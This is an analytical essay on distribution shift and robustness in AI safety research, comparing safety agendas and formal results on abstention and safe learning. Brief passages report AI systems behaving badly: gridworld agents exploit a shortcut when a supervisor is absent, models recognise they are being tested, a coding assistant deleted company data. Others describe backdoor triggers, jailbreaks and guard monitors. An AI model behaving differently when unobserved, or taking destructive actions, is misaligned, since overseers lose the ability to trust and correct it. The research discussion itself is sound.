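OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone. If each correct answer earned one point and each mistake lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. If each mistake lost nine points, both would score lower than a model that never answered.

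Some newer tests penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience*, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, deducts a point for a wrong answer and nothing for declining. Under this rule, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, but that threshold is still too low for decisions where a mistake does much more harm than a success does good. The Brier score in ConfidenceBench also penalises confident errors. Better grading removes a reason to guess, but a model must also estimate accurately how likely it is to be right. If it learns when to decline by training on familiar questions, a distribution shift can make these estimates wrong as well as its answers.

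### Learning when a mistake is irreversible

The decision rule requires known gains, losses and probabilities, but a system in a new environment may have to learn them. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees do this by trying every action, on the assumption that later successes can make up for early mistakes. That assumption fails for a surgical robot, because later successes can't make up for seriously injuring a patient.

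*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, the other to a reward of 0, and neither choice can be undone. The agent doesn't know which is which, so it can only guess. Over 1,000 steps it will earn 500 on average, compared with 1,000 for an agent that knows the answer. The difference is called regret, and here it grows in proportion to the number of steps.

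#### With a mentor

A mentor who knows the right action solves the problem, provided that the agent knows when to ask. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), an earlier paper, makes the point that access to help is insufficient without some way to decide when to use it. Plaut and colleagues base the decision on similarity. Their main assumption, local generalisation, is that advice from one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one:

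|μ(s, mentor's action in s) − μ(s, mentor's action in s′)| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, s is the current situation, and s′ is an earlier one. L is now a constant that limits how quickly advice can become worse as the situation changes. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably need the same treatment.

The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm, which proposes an action. If the mentor recommended that action in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent takes it; otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also sometimes asks at random, so that the learning algorithm keeps receiving feedback. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's regret relative to the mentor and its number of requests both grow more slowly than the number of steps. The agent's average performance therefore approaches the mentor's, and its requests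 become rarer.

Avoiding catastrophe is a stricter requirement than a low average error, because small risks add up over many steps. The proof therefore first shows that the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's shrinks towards zero as the planned number of steps grows.

In practice, the number of requests could be enormous. Their limit for avoiding catastrophe grows with the number of steps T as

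T^((2n + 1) / (2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps would allow about 32,000 requests if n is 1, and about 530,000 if n is 10. These are upper limits, and an agent might need fewer, but a camera image has far more than ten dimensions.

The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. A live database and its test copy can look almost the same on screen, so local generalisation holds only if the description of the situation places them far apart. The CoinRun agent's features, which apparently left out the coin, would fail this requirement. The theorem also limits how complicated the mentor's behaviour can be and assumes the mentor is always available.

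#### Without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with a safe way to abstain. At each step the agent either follows a policy it has already learned or abstains, which always earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent observes the policy's payoff only when it follows the policy.

They assume that the policy works in one fully familiar situation, and that its reward changes gradually with distance from that situation. They also assume that the agent can measure this distance and that its inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

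Two results show the limits of any such method. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an algorithm that always acts on its first input can have infinite expected regret, because the loss from that one action may be arbitrarily large. Cautious algorithms can also have high regret. Suppose that all 1,000 inputs are at a distance of 1,000 from the familiar situation, and that the reward may fall by 1 for each unit of distance. The policy might then earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. An algorithm that tries the policy even once risks losing 999, and one that never tries it may miss a total reward of 1,000. No algorithm can guarantee low regret in both cases.

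Liaw and Plaut's algorithm falls between these extremes. It divides the possible inputs into small cells and abstains in those too far from the familiar situation. In nearer cells, where a mistake can do only limited harm, it follows the policy until the evidence shows that doing so is harmful. This trusted region is larger when the agent has more steps ahead of it, because it then has longer to benefit from what it learns. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret per step approaches zero.

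This guarantee allows some serious mistakes, as long as their total is small compared with the number of steps. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten intervals per dimension, two dimensions give 100 cells and ten give 10 billion. The agent never improves its original policy, although in practice it could learn from its experience during deployment. The assumption of a fixed distribution is also a major restriction, because deployment can differ from training but cannot keep changing. An agent whose actions influence its next inputs, like the program that steered the racing car, would violate this assumption.

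## How do safety research agendas rank robustness and uncertainty?

A system may perform badly in unfamiliar conditions, and it may also fail to detect that it is doing so. In 2016, AI safety researchers treated these as two parts of one problem. Later research agendas, which list and group problems for the field to work on, have mostly separated the two. The agendas also differ in how they define robustness, what they group it with and how much priority they give it.

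### One problem with two aims

Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and sorted the causes into three groups. The designer may choose the wrong objective. The objective may be right but impractical to check often. Or the objective may be right but the system may still learn the wrong thing, for example because its training data are insufficient or poorly chosen. They put distribution shift in the last group, along with safe exploration, the problem of letting a system try new actions without doing serious damage.

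The running example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a fictional cleaning robot. If it learned its job on factory floors, it may use cleaning materials too harsh for an office. If it has never encountered a pet, it may try to wash one with soap. The robot could make either mistake even with a sensible objective.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sets two aims for a system on a new distribution. It should often perform well, and it should recognize when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. A system can achieve either aim without the other. Suppose a road-scene classifier makes 300 mistakes on 1,000 night images. Its developers could improve its accuracy until it makes only 150, or they could train it to refer doubtful images to a person without changing its accuracy. If it refers 350 images, including 250 it would have got wrong, only 50 mistakes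 get through. The second result is better if somebody is available to check the 350 images.

A model may be unable to predict accurately on inputs that look nothing like its training data, but it could still correctly estimate that its error rate is high. Amodei and colleagues were particularly worried about safety checks that depend on learning, such as a vision system that judges whether a robot's route is clear. After a shift, such a check may fail at the same time as the system it is meant to protect, possibly without anyone noticing.

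"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not rank its five problems. It predicts that all of them will matter more as systems rely more on reinforcement learning, work in more complex environments and act with less human control. Distribution shift was one of the better-studied problems on the list. The paper's section on it mostly reviews methods from statistics and econometrics. The paper reports much less earlier work on side effects or on systems that game their objectives.

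### The lava world

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests agents on eight safety problems in small grid worlds. The agent receives a reward, and a second score, hidden from the agent, measures what the researchers actually want. The paper classifies a problem as one of robustness if the reward and the hidden score are identical, and as one of specification if they differ, because the reward then leaves out something that matters.

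In the world that tests distribution shift, the agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point for every step. The bridge is always in the same place during training, but it is one cell higher or lower in the test.

The researchers trained two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. In the test, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5. An agent that reached the goal in 12 steps would score 38, and one that wandered for the full 100 steps −100. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out.

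The test was harsh because the agents had practised on only one layout. Leike and colleagues did this deliberately, since training on many layouts would have made the test layout familiar. As with the stars and moons, two rules fitted the training equally well, because an agent would earn the same reward whether it memorised the route or looked for the bridge. The result shows that even a small shift can cause complete failure, but testing two algorithms from 2017 on a toy problem can't show how often current systems fail like this.

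*AI Safety Gridworlds* describes two kinds of solution, which only loosely resemble the two aims in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. An agent could watch where the lava is and steer around it. Or it could choose the route that stays as far from the lava as possible, which protects it even from changes it fails to notice.

### Why robustness might deserve less priority

Leike and colleagues suggest that safety researchers should give specification problems higher priority than robustness problems. They reason that an agent usually collects more reward as it becomes more robust, so it has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, but an agent with a faulty reward has no incentive to correct the fault and may even benefit from it. Robustness problems therefore tend to correct themselves, while specification problems don't.

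The lava world itself poses a problem for this argument. The bridge never moved during training, so an agent gained nothing by being ready for it to move. A route further from the lava may also take more steps, and since each step lowers the score by a point, training would then discourage the safer route. An agent has an incentive to become robust only if it meets the new conditions while it is still learning. An agent that keeps learning after deployment might correct itself after its first fall into the lava, but that is too late if the fall destroys it.

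The argument is more convincing about developers than about agents. A company whose robots keep falling into lava will lose customers, so it has a commercial reason to fix them, but it may have no such reason to fix a system that pleases customers while doing harm.

Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun is a robustness problem by the test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, because the reward was correct, even though an agent that runs past the coin is pursuing the wrong goal. If such failures count as robustness problems, the case for putting robustness second is weaker, since a capable agent with the wrong goal is one of the dangers that worry safety researchers most.

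In "absent supervisor", another of the eight problems, a shortcut crosses a yellow cell. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the cell if a supervisor is present and none if the supervisor is absent, and it can tell which is the case. The researchers wanted the agent to avoid the cell in both cases, but both algorithms learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. Leike and colleagues classified this as a specification problem because the reward did not penalize the unobserved shortcut, although a change from supervised to unsupervised operation is also a distribution shift.

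In 2018, Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind kept the two categories and added a third, dividing safety into specification, robustness and assurance in *Building safe artificial intelligence*. Specification means defining what the system should do, robustness means keeping it within safe limits when something disturbs it, and assurance means being able to monitor and control it while it runs. They listed distribution shift, hostile inputs and unsafe exploration as threats to robustness, and uncertainty estimates among the ways to prevent such failures, so robustness and uncertainty were still grouped together. They also counted recovery as part of robustness, so a system that makes a mistake and then returns to a safe state can still be robust.

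### Rare events, adversaries and monitors

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) groups research problems into four categories: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety covers wider risks to how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks. Two of the paper's four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 agenda.

Hendrycks and colleagues divided robustness into two parts, withstanding rare and extreme events and withstanding adversaries. The rare events include a stop sign that is tilted, partly hidden or displayed on a panel of lights. Sometimes a car should ignore a stop sign, for example when it is printed on a shirt or when a traffic officer is holding it upside down. Each case is uncommon, but there are a great many of them, and an error can kill someone. They pointed out that petabytes of driving data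 had not made cars robust to such cases.

They also argued that matching human robustness wouldn't be enough, because people cope badly with some rare events too, such as the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19. This is a higher standard than the 2016 agenda's, which asked only that a system often perform well on the new distribution. They therefore wanted benchmarks with shifts that cause large drops in accuracy, including events that are hard even for people. They also wanted researchers to study agents that competently carry out the wrong routine, such as an assistant that can book flights with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. They still counted these failures, which resemble goal misgeneralisation, as part of robustness.

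"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" argues that research on adversarial robustness has concentrated too much on changes too small for a person to notice. Someone trying to get malware past a detector has no reason to make it look harmless to a person. The paper suggests that research on adversaries and research on rare, extreme events might eventually merge, since a system that can withstand the worst an attacker can do may also cope better with extreme events that happen by chance.

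"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed that a system use its own uncertainty to decide when to be careful. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) treats uncertainty mainly as information for human operators, who have to decide when to trust a system and when to override it. Operators who can't tell may defer to the system too often. The 2021 paper therefore puts calibration under monitoring, and describes calibration on data unlike the training data as the greater challenge.

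They put anomaly detection there too. They wanted it to warn operators of unfamiliar hazards and to reveal people misusing a system, who have a reason to try new methods. A detector might also trigger a safe default automatically. They noted that detectors for large images still could not reliably recognise random noise as unusual. They also wanted detectors to raise few false alarms and to separate harmless anomalies from dangerous ones.

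*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) does not rank its four categories, but it partly answers the argument that commercial incentives will make systems robust anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that there are incentives to make systems partly robust, but say these don't extend to rare events outside anyone's experience. A carmaker that has fixed the thousand most common failures will see little commercial return from fixing the next thousand, even if one of them could cause a disaster.

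Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside later compared safety problems in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022) by importance, neglectedness (how little work others are already doing) and tractability (how much progress more work would bring). These criteria help show where the 2017 and 2021 agendas disagree. Leike and colleagues argued that an agent has an incentive to become more robust but none to correct a faulty reward, not that robustness was unimportant. If developers have a similar incentive, robustness should be less neglected, but according to the 2021 agenda that incentive covers common shifts and not rare ones. A single priority for "robustness" would then be too coarse, because safety researchers could contribute more on rare and severe shifts than on the everyday ones that companies would deal with anyway.

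### The agendas of 2025

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) summarises the views of more than 100 participants from 11 countries at a conference in Singapore. It defines robust systems as those that "continue to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances", including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to cause failure.

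The section on robustness is much narrower than the definition. It covers three problems that each involve an attacker. Users may send harmful inputs, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. People may also tamper with the weights of a model they have downloaded, or copy a model's abilities by training another model to imitate it. Before turning to these attacks, the section briefly mentions training on novel inputs as a way to make a system behave properly in more circumstances.

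Tegmark and colleagues discuss unfamiliar situations under the heading of specification. They warn that a specification that suits the training and test inputs may reward unacceptable behaviour in new circumstances, and cite *Goal Misgeneralization* by Shah and colleagues as support. That paper is an odd fit there because goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the specification is correct, so by the Gridworlds test it would belong under robustness.

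*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) divided the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (those that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems), and concentrated on the first two. It distinguished misalignment from mistakes by whether the system knows that it is causing harm its developers don't want. An agent that understands its developers' wishes but pursues another goal is misaligned, while a medical model that fails on scans from a new hospital makes a mistake. DeepMind expected ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most such mistakes.

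This division puts loss of competence under distribution shift in the category that DeepMind set aside, and the more worrying cases of goal misgeneralisation under misalignment, one of the two categories it concentrated on. The plan still includes robust training and uncertainty estimates as ways to prevent or detect misalignment. The division depends on being able to tell what a system knows, which is hard to do from its behaviour. For example, the CoinRun agent ran past the coin but showed no sign of knowing that its developers wanted something else.

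Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) has a similar pattern. Its robustness section is about adversarial attacks, especially jailbreaks. It presents anomaly detection as a way to monitor AI systems that may be untrustworthy. It covers unfamiliar conditions under the heading of understanding models, where one suggested topic is how a model's persona (the character it has learned to adopt) affects its behaviour out-of-distribution.

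### The position in 2026

A second conference in Singapore, in May 2026, led to an updated agenda with contributors from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) keeps the previous year's definition of robustness, including the reference to unfamiliar inputs. It renames the "Robustness" section "Adversarial Robustness", although the earlier section was already about attackers. It also moves tampering to a section on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

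The agenda names three priorities as critical in light of the past year: preventing misuse and preparing society for it, making open-weight models safer, and overseeing AI systems that may undermine human control. Natural distribution shift is not one of them. Casper and Mindermann base these priorities largely on recent events. In one competition, participants found over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI products. Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models.

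The 2026 agenda covers general-purpose AI and excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Five years earlier, road signs had been a leading example of why robustness mattered. Casper and Mindermann argue that a self-driving car may be highly autonomous and drive better than any person, but the risk of losing control of it is negligible because it can do only one thing. This is a reasonable judgement about loss of control, but the Tempe crash showed that self-driving cars can still be unsafe.

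The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review backed by 29 governments, puts more emphasis on ordinary failures. It divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, and it counts both unreliable performance and loss of control as malfunctions. This difference in emphasis need not be a disagreement, because the report reviews risks while the Singapore agenda lists research to do.

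The table compares the agendas that set out a definition or a section on robustness.

| Agenda | What a robust system withstands | Where uncertainty belongs | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | A new distribution | In the same problem | One of five problems, unranked |
| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | Shift, adversaries, changes to itself, the risks of exploring | A possible aid to robustness | Lower than specification |
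| DeepMind, 2018 | Shift, hostile inputs, unsafe exploration | Under robustness | One of three areas, unranked |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Rare events and adversaries | Under monitoring | One of four areas, unranked |
| Tegmark and colleagues, 2025 | By definition, unfamiliar and hostile inputs; in the section itself, attackers | No main heading | Part of system design |
| Casper and Mindermann, 2026 | The same definition; a section on attackers only | Spread over several sections | Natural shift not among the three critical priorities |

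### Has natural shift lost ground or changed its name?

Many failures that count as distribution shift appear in the 2026 agenda, but under other headings.

Under agent safety, Casper and Mindermann discuss models' tendency to use tools to carry out harmful requests that they would refuse in chat. Under evaluation, they discuss the difference between test results and real use, citing Rabanser and colleagues' work on agent reliability and asking for benchmarks that better predict reliability. Under the study of personas, they discuss whether good conduct carries over to new situations. They think this research could provide evidence that a system will stay safe in such situations, but doubt that it will be enough for strong assurances.

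The absent supervisor problem also appears today as evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The agent in the 2017 version was told whether a supervisor was present, but current models can sometimes work out from the details of a test that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, found so much evaluation awareness in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

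Casper and Mindermann use self-driving cars to explain why testing one agent at a time isn't enough. A car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, because they don't behave exactly as people do. This is a natural distribution shift, although the agenda discusses it as a problem of testing several agents together.

The proposed remedies have changed more than the failures have. In 2016, researchers hoped that the system itself would cope with new conditions or recognise that it could not. The 2026 agenda puts more weight on limiting damage through controls outside the system. For the incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's data, it proposes sandboxing, which restricts what an agent can affect. Sandboxing limits the damage whatever caused the failure, so nobody has to establish first whether the conditions were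 unfamiliar. It helps less when the agent needs broad access to do its job.

Uncertainty is now similarly scattered. The section on truthfulness covers part of it, distinguishing a model that says something false because its beliefs are wrong from one that says something it believes to be false. The section on specification covers uncertainty about what the user wants. Another part has moved to separate guard systems. Casper and Mindermann describe a proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would not act itself. It would estimate the probability that another system's planned action is unsafe, and block the action if the probability was too high.

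The user of the uncertainty estimate has therefore changed from the system itself to a human operator, and now in some proposals to another AI system. The estimate still needs to be calibrated under shift. Suppose a guard allows any action that it estimates is less than 1% likely to do harm. If it estimates 0.5% for unfamiliar actions but the true figure is 5%, it will allow all of them, and out of 10,000 about 500 will do harm instead of the 50 the estimates imply. The guard would need to be reliable on the kinds of action that its training did not cover. Casper and Mindermann mention that some versions of the proposal could guarantee limits on error, but any such guarantee depends on assumptions about the actions the guard will encounter.

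Other topics have lost priority rather than just being renamed. The 2026 agenda excludes narrow systems, such as a pneumonia detector that fails at a new hospital or a sepsis alarm that misses most cases. Calibration had its own subsection in 2021 but has no heading in the 2026 agenda. Anomaly detectors, which Hendrycks and colleagues discussed at length, now appear in a short list of possible monitors.

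This is evidence about the priorities of people who study general-purpose AI, and much weaker evidence about research as a whole. Benchmarks and methods for natural shift have continued to appear in medicine, robotics and other fields. The number of pages about a problem in an agenda is also a crude measure of its importance, since a well-studied problem may need less explanation.

A focus on recent incidents could understate the harm from natural shift. The victim of a cyberattack or a fake image may report it, but a wrong diagnosis caused by a new scanner may look like any other wrong diagnosis. Incident counts are also an uncertain guide to research needs, since Casper and Mindermann judge that existing methods could have prevented many of the recent incidents. Plaut argues that unfamiliar situations deserve much higher priority, and the next section examines his argument.

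### A legal requirement

European law still treats robustness in the older and broader sense, and applies it to many of the narrow systems that the Singapore agenda leaves out. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in its environment, and backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. If it keeps learning in use, the provider must also guard against feedback loops in which biased outputs become new inputs. Protection against attackers is a separate requirement. The article sets no numerical threshold and does not require calibrated confidence, so a provider could satisfy its wording with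 a system that gives no reliable indication of when it is likely to be wrong. These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

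## Is distribution shift the central safety problem?

Plaut argues that many safety failures result from wrong behaviour under distribution shift, and that researchers may have underexplored this common cause. He includes some cases of medical error, cybercrime and rogue AI. In simplified form, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The system behaved acceptably in training, since otherwise its developers would not have deployed it.
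2. It does harm in use.
3. The harm therefore probably comes from a difference between the training and deployment environments.

He grants that the argument has exceptions and calls it a useful way to look at AI safety, but not the only one. He does not go as far as calling distribution shift the central problem.

Plaut also thinks that shift is inevitable and that constant supervision wouldn't solve the problem. People are often too slow to check each action before it happens, and a supervising AI system could fail under the same shift. He therefore wants agents to recognise unfamiliar conditions, ask for help and act cautiously until it arrives. Under this proposal the agent has to find the problem, whereas most research on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check) leaves that to the overseer. The proposal therefore relies heavily on detection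 methods, which did poorly in CoinRun.

### Faults that were already there

Risk in deployment is the sum of the error that developers measured, the error that their tests missed and the error that distribution shift added. Shift is the central safety problem only if the first two are small.

Plaut accepts that developers sometimes leave faults uncorrected. They may find a fault and release the system anyway, or reward a fault without recognising it as one, as may have happened with InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting.

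Other faults are too rare for the tests to find. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 conversation out of 100,000. If its developers test it on 10,000 conversations, they have a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous advice. The chatbot then has 10 million conversations with the public, and about 100 of them contain dangerous advice, even though they are the same kind of conversations as in the tests and no shift has occurred. From a clean result on 10,000 conversations, the developers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would allow 3,000 such conversations out of 10 million. The first premise is therefore weakest for the most widely used systems.

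One of Plaut's own examples may belong here. He cites Kärkkäinen and Joo's finding that face classifiers trained mostly on white faces did poorly on other faces, while models with the same architecture did better when trained on racially balanced data. This is good evidence that the training data caused the weakness. But the weakness probably existed before anyone deployed the models, as the road-scene classifier's weakness at night did, and testing each group separately would have revealed it. A change in who uses the system makes such a fault more harmful but doesn't create it.

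### Harm that shift does not explain

Even if a system does more harm in use than in training, shift may account for only part of it. If dangerous advice occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations like those in training and in 4 of 100,000 in use, the share that the shift accounts for is

(deployment rate − training rate) / deployment rate = (4 − 1) / 4 = 75%

Calculating this requires both rates, which accident reports rarely give. The best-documented causes of the Tempe crash, another of Plaut's examples, had little to do with training data.

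*Breaking down the training deployment dichotomy* points out that training and deployment differ in several ways, and recommends identifying which of these differences an argument relies on. For example, developers change a model's parameters during training but often leave them fixed during deployment. Mistakes also matter much less in training, and this difference can produce harm by itself. A trading program that places one bad order in every thousand loses no money in a simulator, but the same mistakes, made equally often on the same kind of data, may ruin its owner when it trades with real money.

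Plaut also sets aside harm from several systems interacting when each one behaves safely on its own. Suppose a thousand trading programs each sell a few shares whenever the price falls. One such program is harmless, but together they can turn a small fall into a crash. Adding programs is a distribution shift, but he doesn't think misgeneralisation is the right word when no single program has started to behave unsafely. He also considers the technical problems behind privacy largely unrelated to distribution shift. A model can reveal a phone number it memorised from its training data even when the prompt is familiar.

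Deliberate misuse is a partial exception. Plaut counts jailbreaks as shift, because a model's refusals have to generalise to hostile inputs. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse may begin with a system working as intended. For example, a fraudster can get a polite email about a late payment without a jailbreak. Sienicki and Sienicki also separate misuse, organisational failure and competition between developers from autonomous misalignment, because their causes and the safeguards they call for may differ.

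### Is the concept too broad?

Hostile prompts, the absence of a supervisor and changes in society all count as distribution shift under the definition P_train ≠ P_deploy. So does nearly every deployment, because real use almost never has exactly the same distribution as the training data. The presence of a shift therefore can't explain why some deployments cause harm and others don't.

Classifying a failure as distribution shift doesn't help a developer choose a remedy either, because different shifts may need different responses. A developer might respond to jailbreaks by training on known attacks, restrict the access of an agent that misbehaves when unobserved, and collect X-rays from a new hospital where a pneumonia detector fails.

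An explanation in terms of shift is more useful when it identifies what changed and predicts what would happen if the change were reversed. Zech and colleagues did this for pneumonia by varying how strongly the hospital predicted the disease.

Liu and colleagues try to make the general idea more precise. They criticise earlier work for relying on informal analogies between shift and safety, and instead match particular shifts with particular safety problems by comparing formal definitions. The table lists four of these matches.

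| Shift | Safety problem | Proposed link |
|---|---|---|
| The proportions of groups change | Unequal error rates between groups | Ordinary training favours the larger groups |
| A misleading feature stops predicting the label | Backdoor attacks | The attacker's trigger is a misleading feature |
| A misleading feature stops predicting the label | Inner alignment failure | Relying on the feature counts as having the wrong objective |
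| New classes appear | Poor estimates of uncertainty | The model has to signal that an input may belong to no known class |

The backdoor link is close. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that a hidden trigger later controls the model's answer. For example, an attacker might add a yellow sticker to some pictures of road signs and label all of those pictures "speed limit". In the training data,

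P(speed limit | sticker) = 1

but on real roads a sticker says nothing about the type of sign. The sticker does what grass does in pictures of cows, so a defence against one kind of misleading feature might work against the other. Liu and colleagues found a few studies that already use this connection. A practical difference remains, since many methods for removing misleading features compare several training domains, and this won't help if the attacker has put the same trigger in all of them.

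The link with inner alignment is weaker. Liu and colleagues take their definition from Hubinger and colleagues (2019), who distinguish the base objective, which training optimises, from the mesa-objective, which the trained system pursues. Inner alignment means that the two agree. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass, its base objective is to predict the label from the picture, and its mesa-objective is supposedly to predict the label from the background. These objectives lead to different labels for a cow on a beach.

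This link works only if a habit of prediction counts as an objective. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with systems that themselves search for ways to achieve something. A classifier that responds to grass doesn't look for grass or for new ways to get it, and Langosco and colleagues' test for goal-directed behaviour would probably classify it as a fixed rule. The base objective is also less clear than the link requires. If training minimises loss on the training data, a skin cancer classifier that relies on a surgeon's ink marks does very well on its base objective, and the fault lies in the data or the objective.

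The two failures do share a cause, since several rules can fit the training data equally well in both cases. Methods that stop a classifier from relying on backgrounds might therefore also help an agent like the one in CoinRun. But the definitions give no reason to expect these methods to work on a system that understands the intended objective and hides a different one. Liu and colleagues describe research on such deception as mostly conceptual analysis, testing and early attempts at mitigation.

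### Will more capable models solve the problem anyway?

Someone could agree that distribution shift causes a great deal of harm and still doubt that it needs separate safety research. If models become more robust as they become more capable, companies will make them robust through ordinary development.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. They took 27 base models and 26 chat models and collected each one's scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they looked for the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, and used it as a capability score:

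capability of model i = w_1 × score_i1 + … + w_12 × score_i12

This one number accounted for 71% of the variation between chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, with scores arranged so that higher always meant safer. For image classifiers, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet.

| Property | Test | Correlation with capability |
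|---|---|---|
| Static robustness | ANLI (difficult language questions) | 81.5% |
| Static robustness | AdvGLUE (altered language questions) | 65.5% |
| Static robustness | ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| Dynamic robustness | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Dynamic robustness | Jailbreaks written by a language model | −42.8% |
| Dynamic robustness | Small, optimised changes to images | −41.8% |
| Calibration error | Language questions | 20.1% |
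| Calibration error | ImageNet | 15.2% |
| Brier score | Language questions | 95.5% |
| Brier score | ImageNet | 98.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. Static tests use a fixed set of hard examples, while dynamic tests use attacks designed to make a model fail. More capable models did better on the static tests and somewhat worse on the dynamic tests.

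The two measures of calibration differ because the Brier score combines two things:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

Suppose a model always states 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The first term is (0.7 − 0.8)² = 0.01, and the second is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The second term, which depends only on how often the model is right, makes up most of the score, but the calibration error in the table leaves it out.

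Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should work only on problems that larger models probably won't solve. Their results support the objection for static robustness, but not for attacks or calibration.

The study's results can't settle the question for distribution shift in general. ImageNet-A was the only test of natural shift in images, and the study didn't test models on data from new hospitals or on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A high rank correlation also doesn't mean that a problem is close to being solved. Three models that scored 10%, 11% and 12% on a safety test would all be unsafe, but their scores would have a perfect rank correlation with capability if each more capable model scored higher.

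The contrast between static and dynamic tests may also have another explanation. The jailbreaks, too, came from a fixed collection that was not tailored to each model. But a jailbreak test measures whether a model refuses a harmful request, whereas ANLI and ImageNet-A measure whether it gets the right answer. Greater capability helps a model answer correctly and may also make it better at carrying out harmful requests. The negative correlations are also imprecise. Even if all 26 chat models contributed, a correlation of −31% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −60% to +10%. For images, the researchers compared only models trained on attacks. Such training often lowers ordinary accuracy, which could produce a negative correlation by itself.

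All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer results are mixed. Recent image models do far better than older ones on unfamiliar distortions. But in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, newer agents handled reworded instructions only modestly better, and in AbstentionBench, larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Capability seems to help more with finding the right answer in unfamiliar conditions than with recognising when to stop.

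*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) begins with the deliberately unhedged claim that AI safety "will not be solved on its own". Another result from Ren and colleagues partly supports this. More capable models knew much more that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and the correlations between capability and safety scores on this measure were between −81% and −88%. Progress that makes a model's ordinary answers more robust therefore also increases the harm that a failed refusal could do.

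### Would better generalisation fix a wrong objective?

Making a system competent in more situations doesn't help if it is competent at the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues' agent, for example, competently followed a bad guide. On this view, the deeper problem is a system that has the wrong objective or works against its overseers.

If training rewards harmful behaviour, the harm can begin during training, without any distribution shift. *My understanding of the alignment problem* treats distribution shift as one of two main problems. It calls them "evaluation breakdown" and "high-level distribution shift", which correspond roughly to outer alignment (whether the training objective matches what people want) and inner alignment.

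Plaut replies that good conduct has to generalise too, including from supervised to unsupervised operation. He is right that a safe system must have this property, but that doesn't show that methods developed for distribution shift can produce it.

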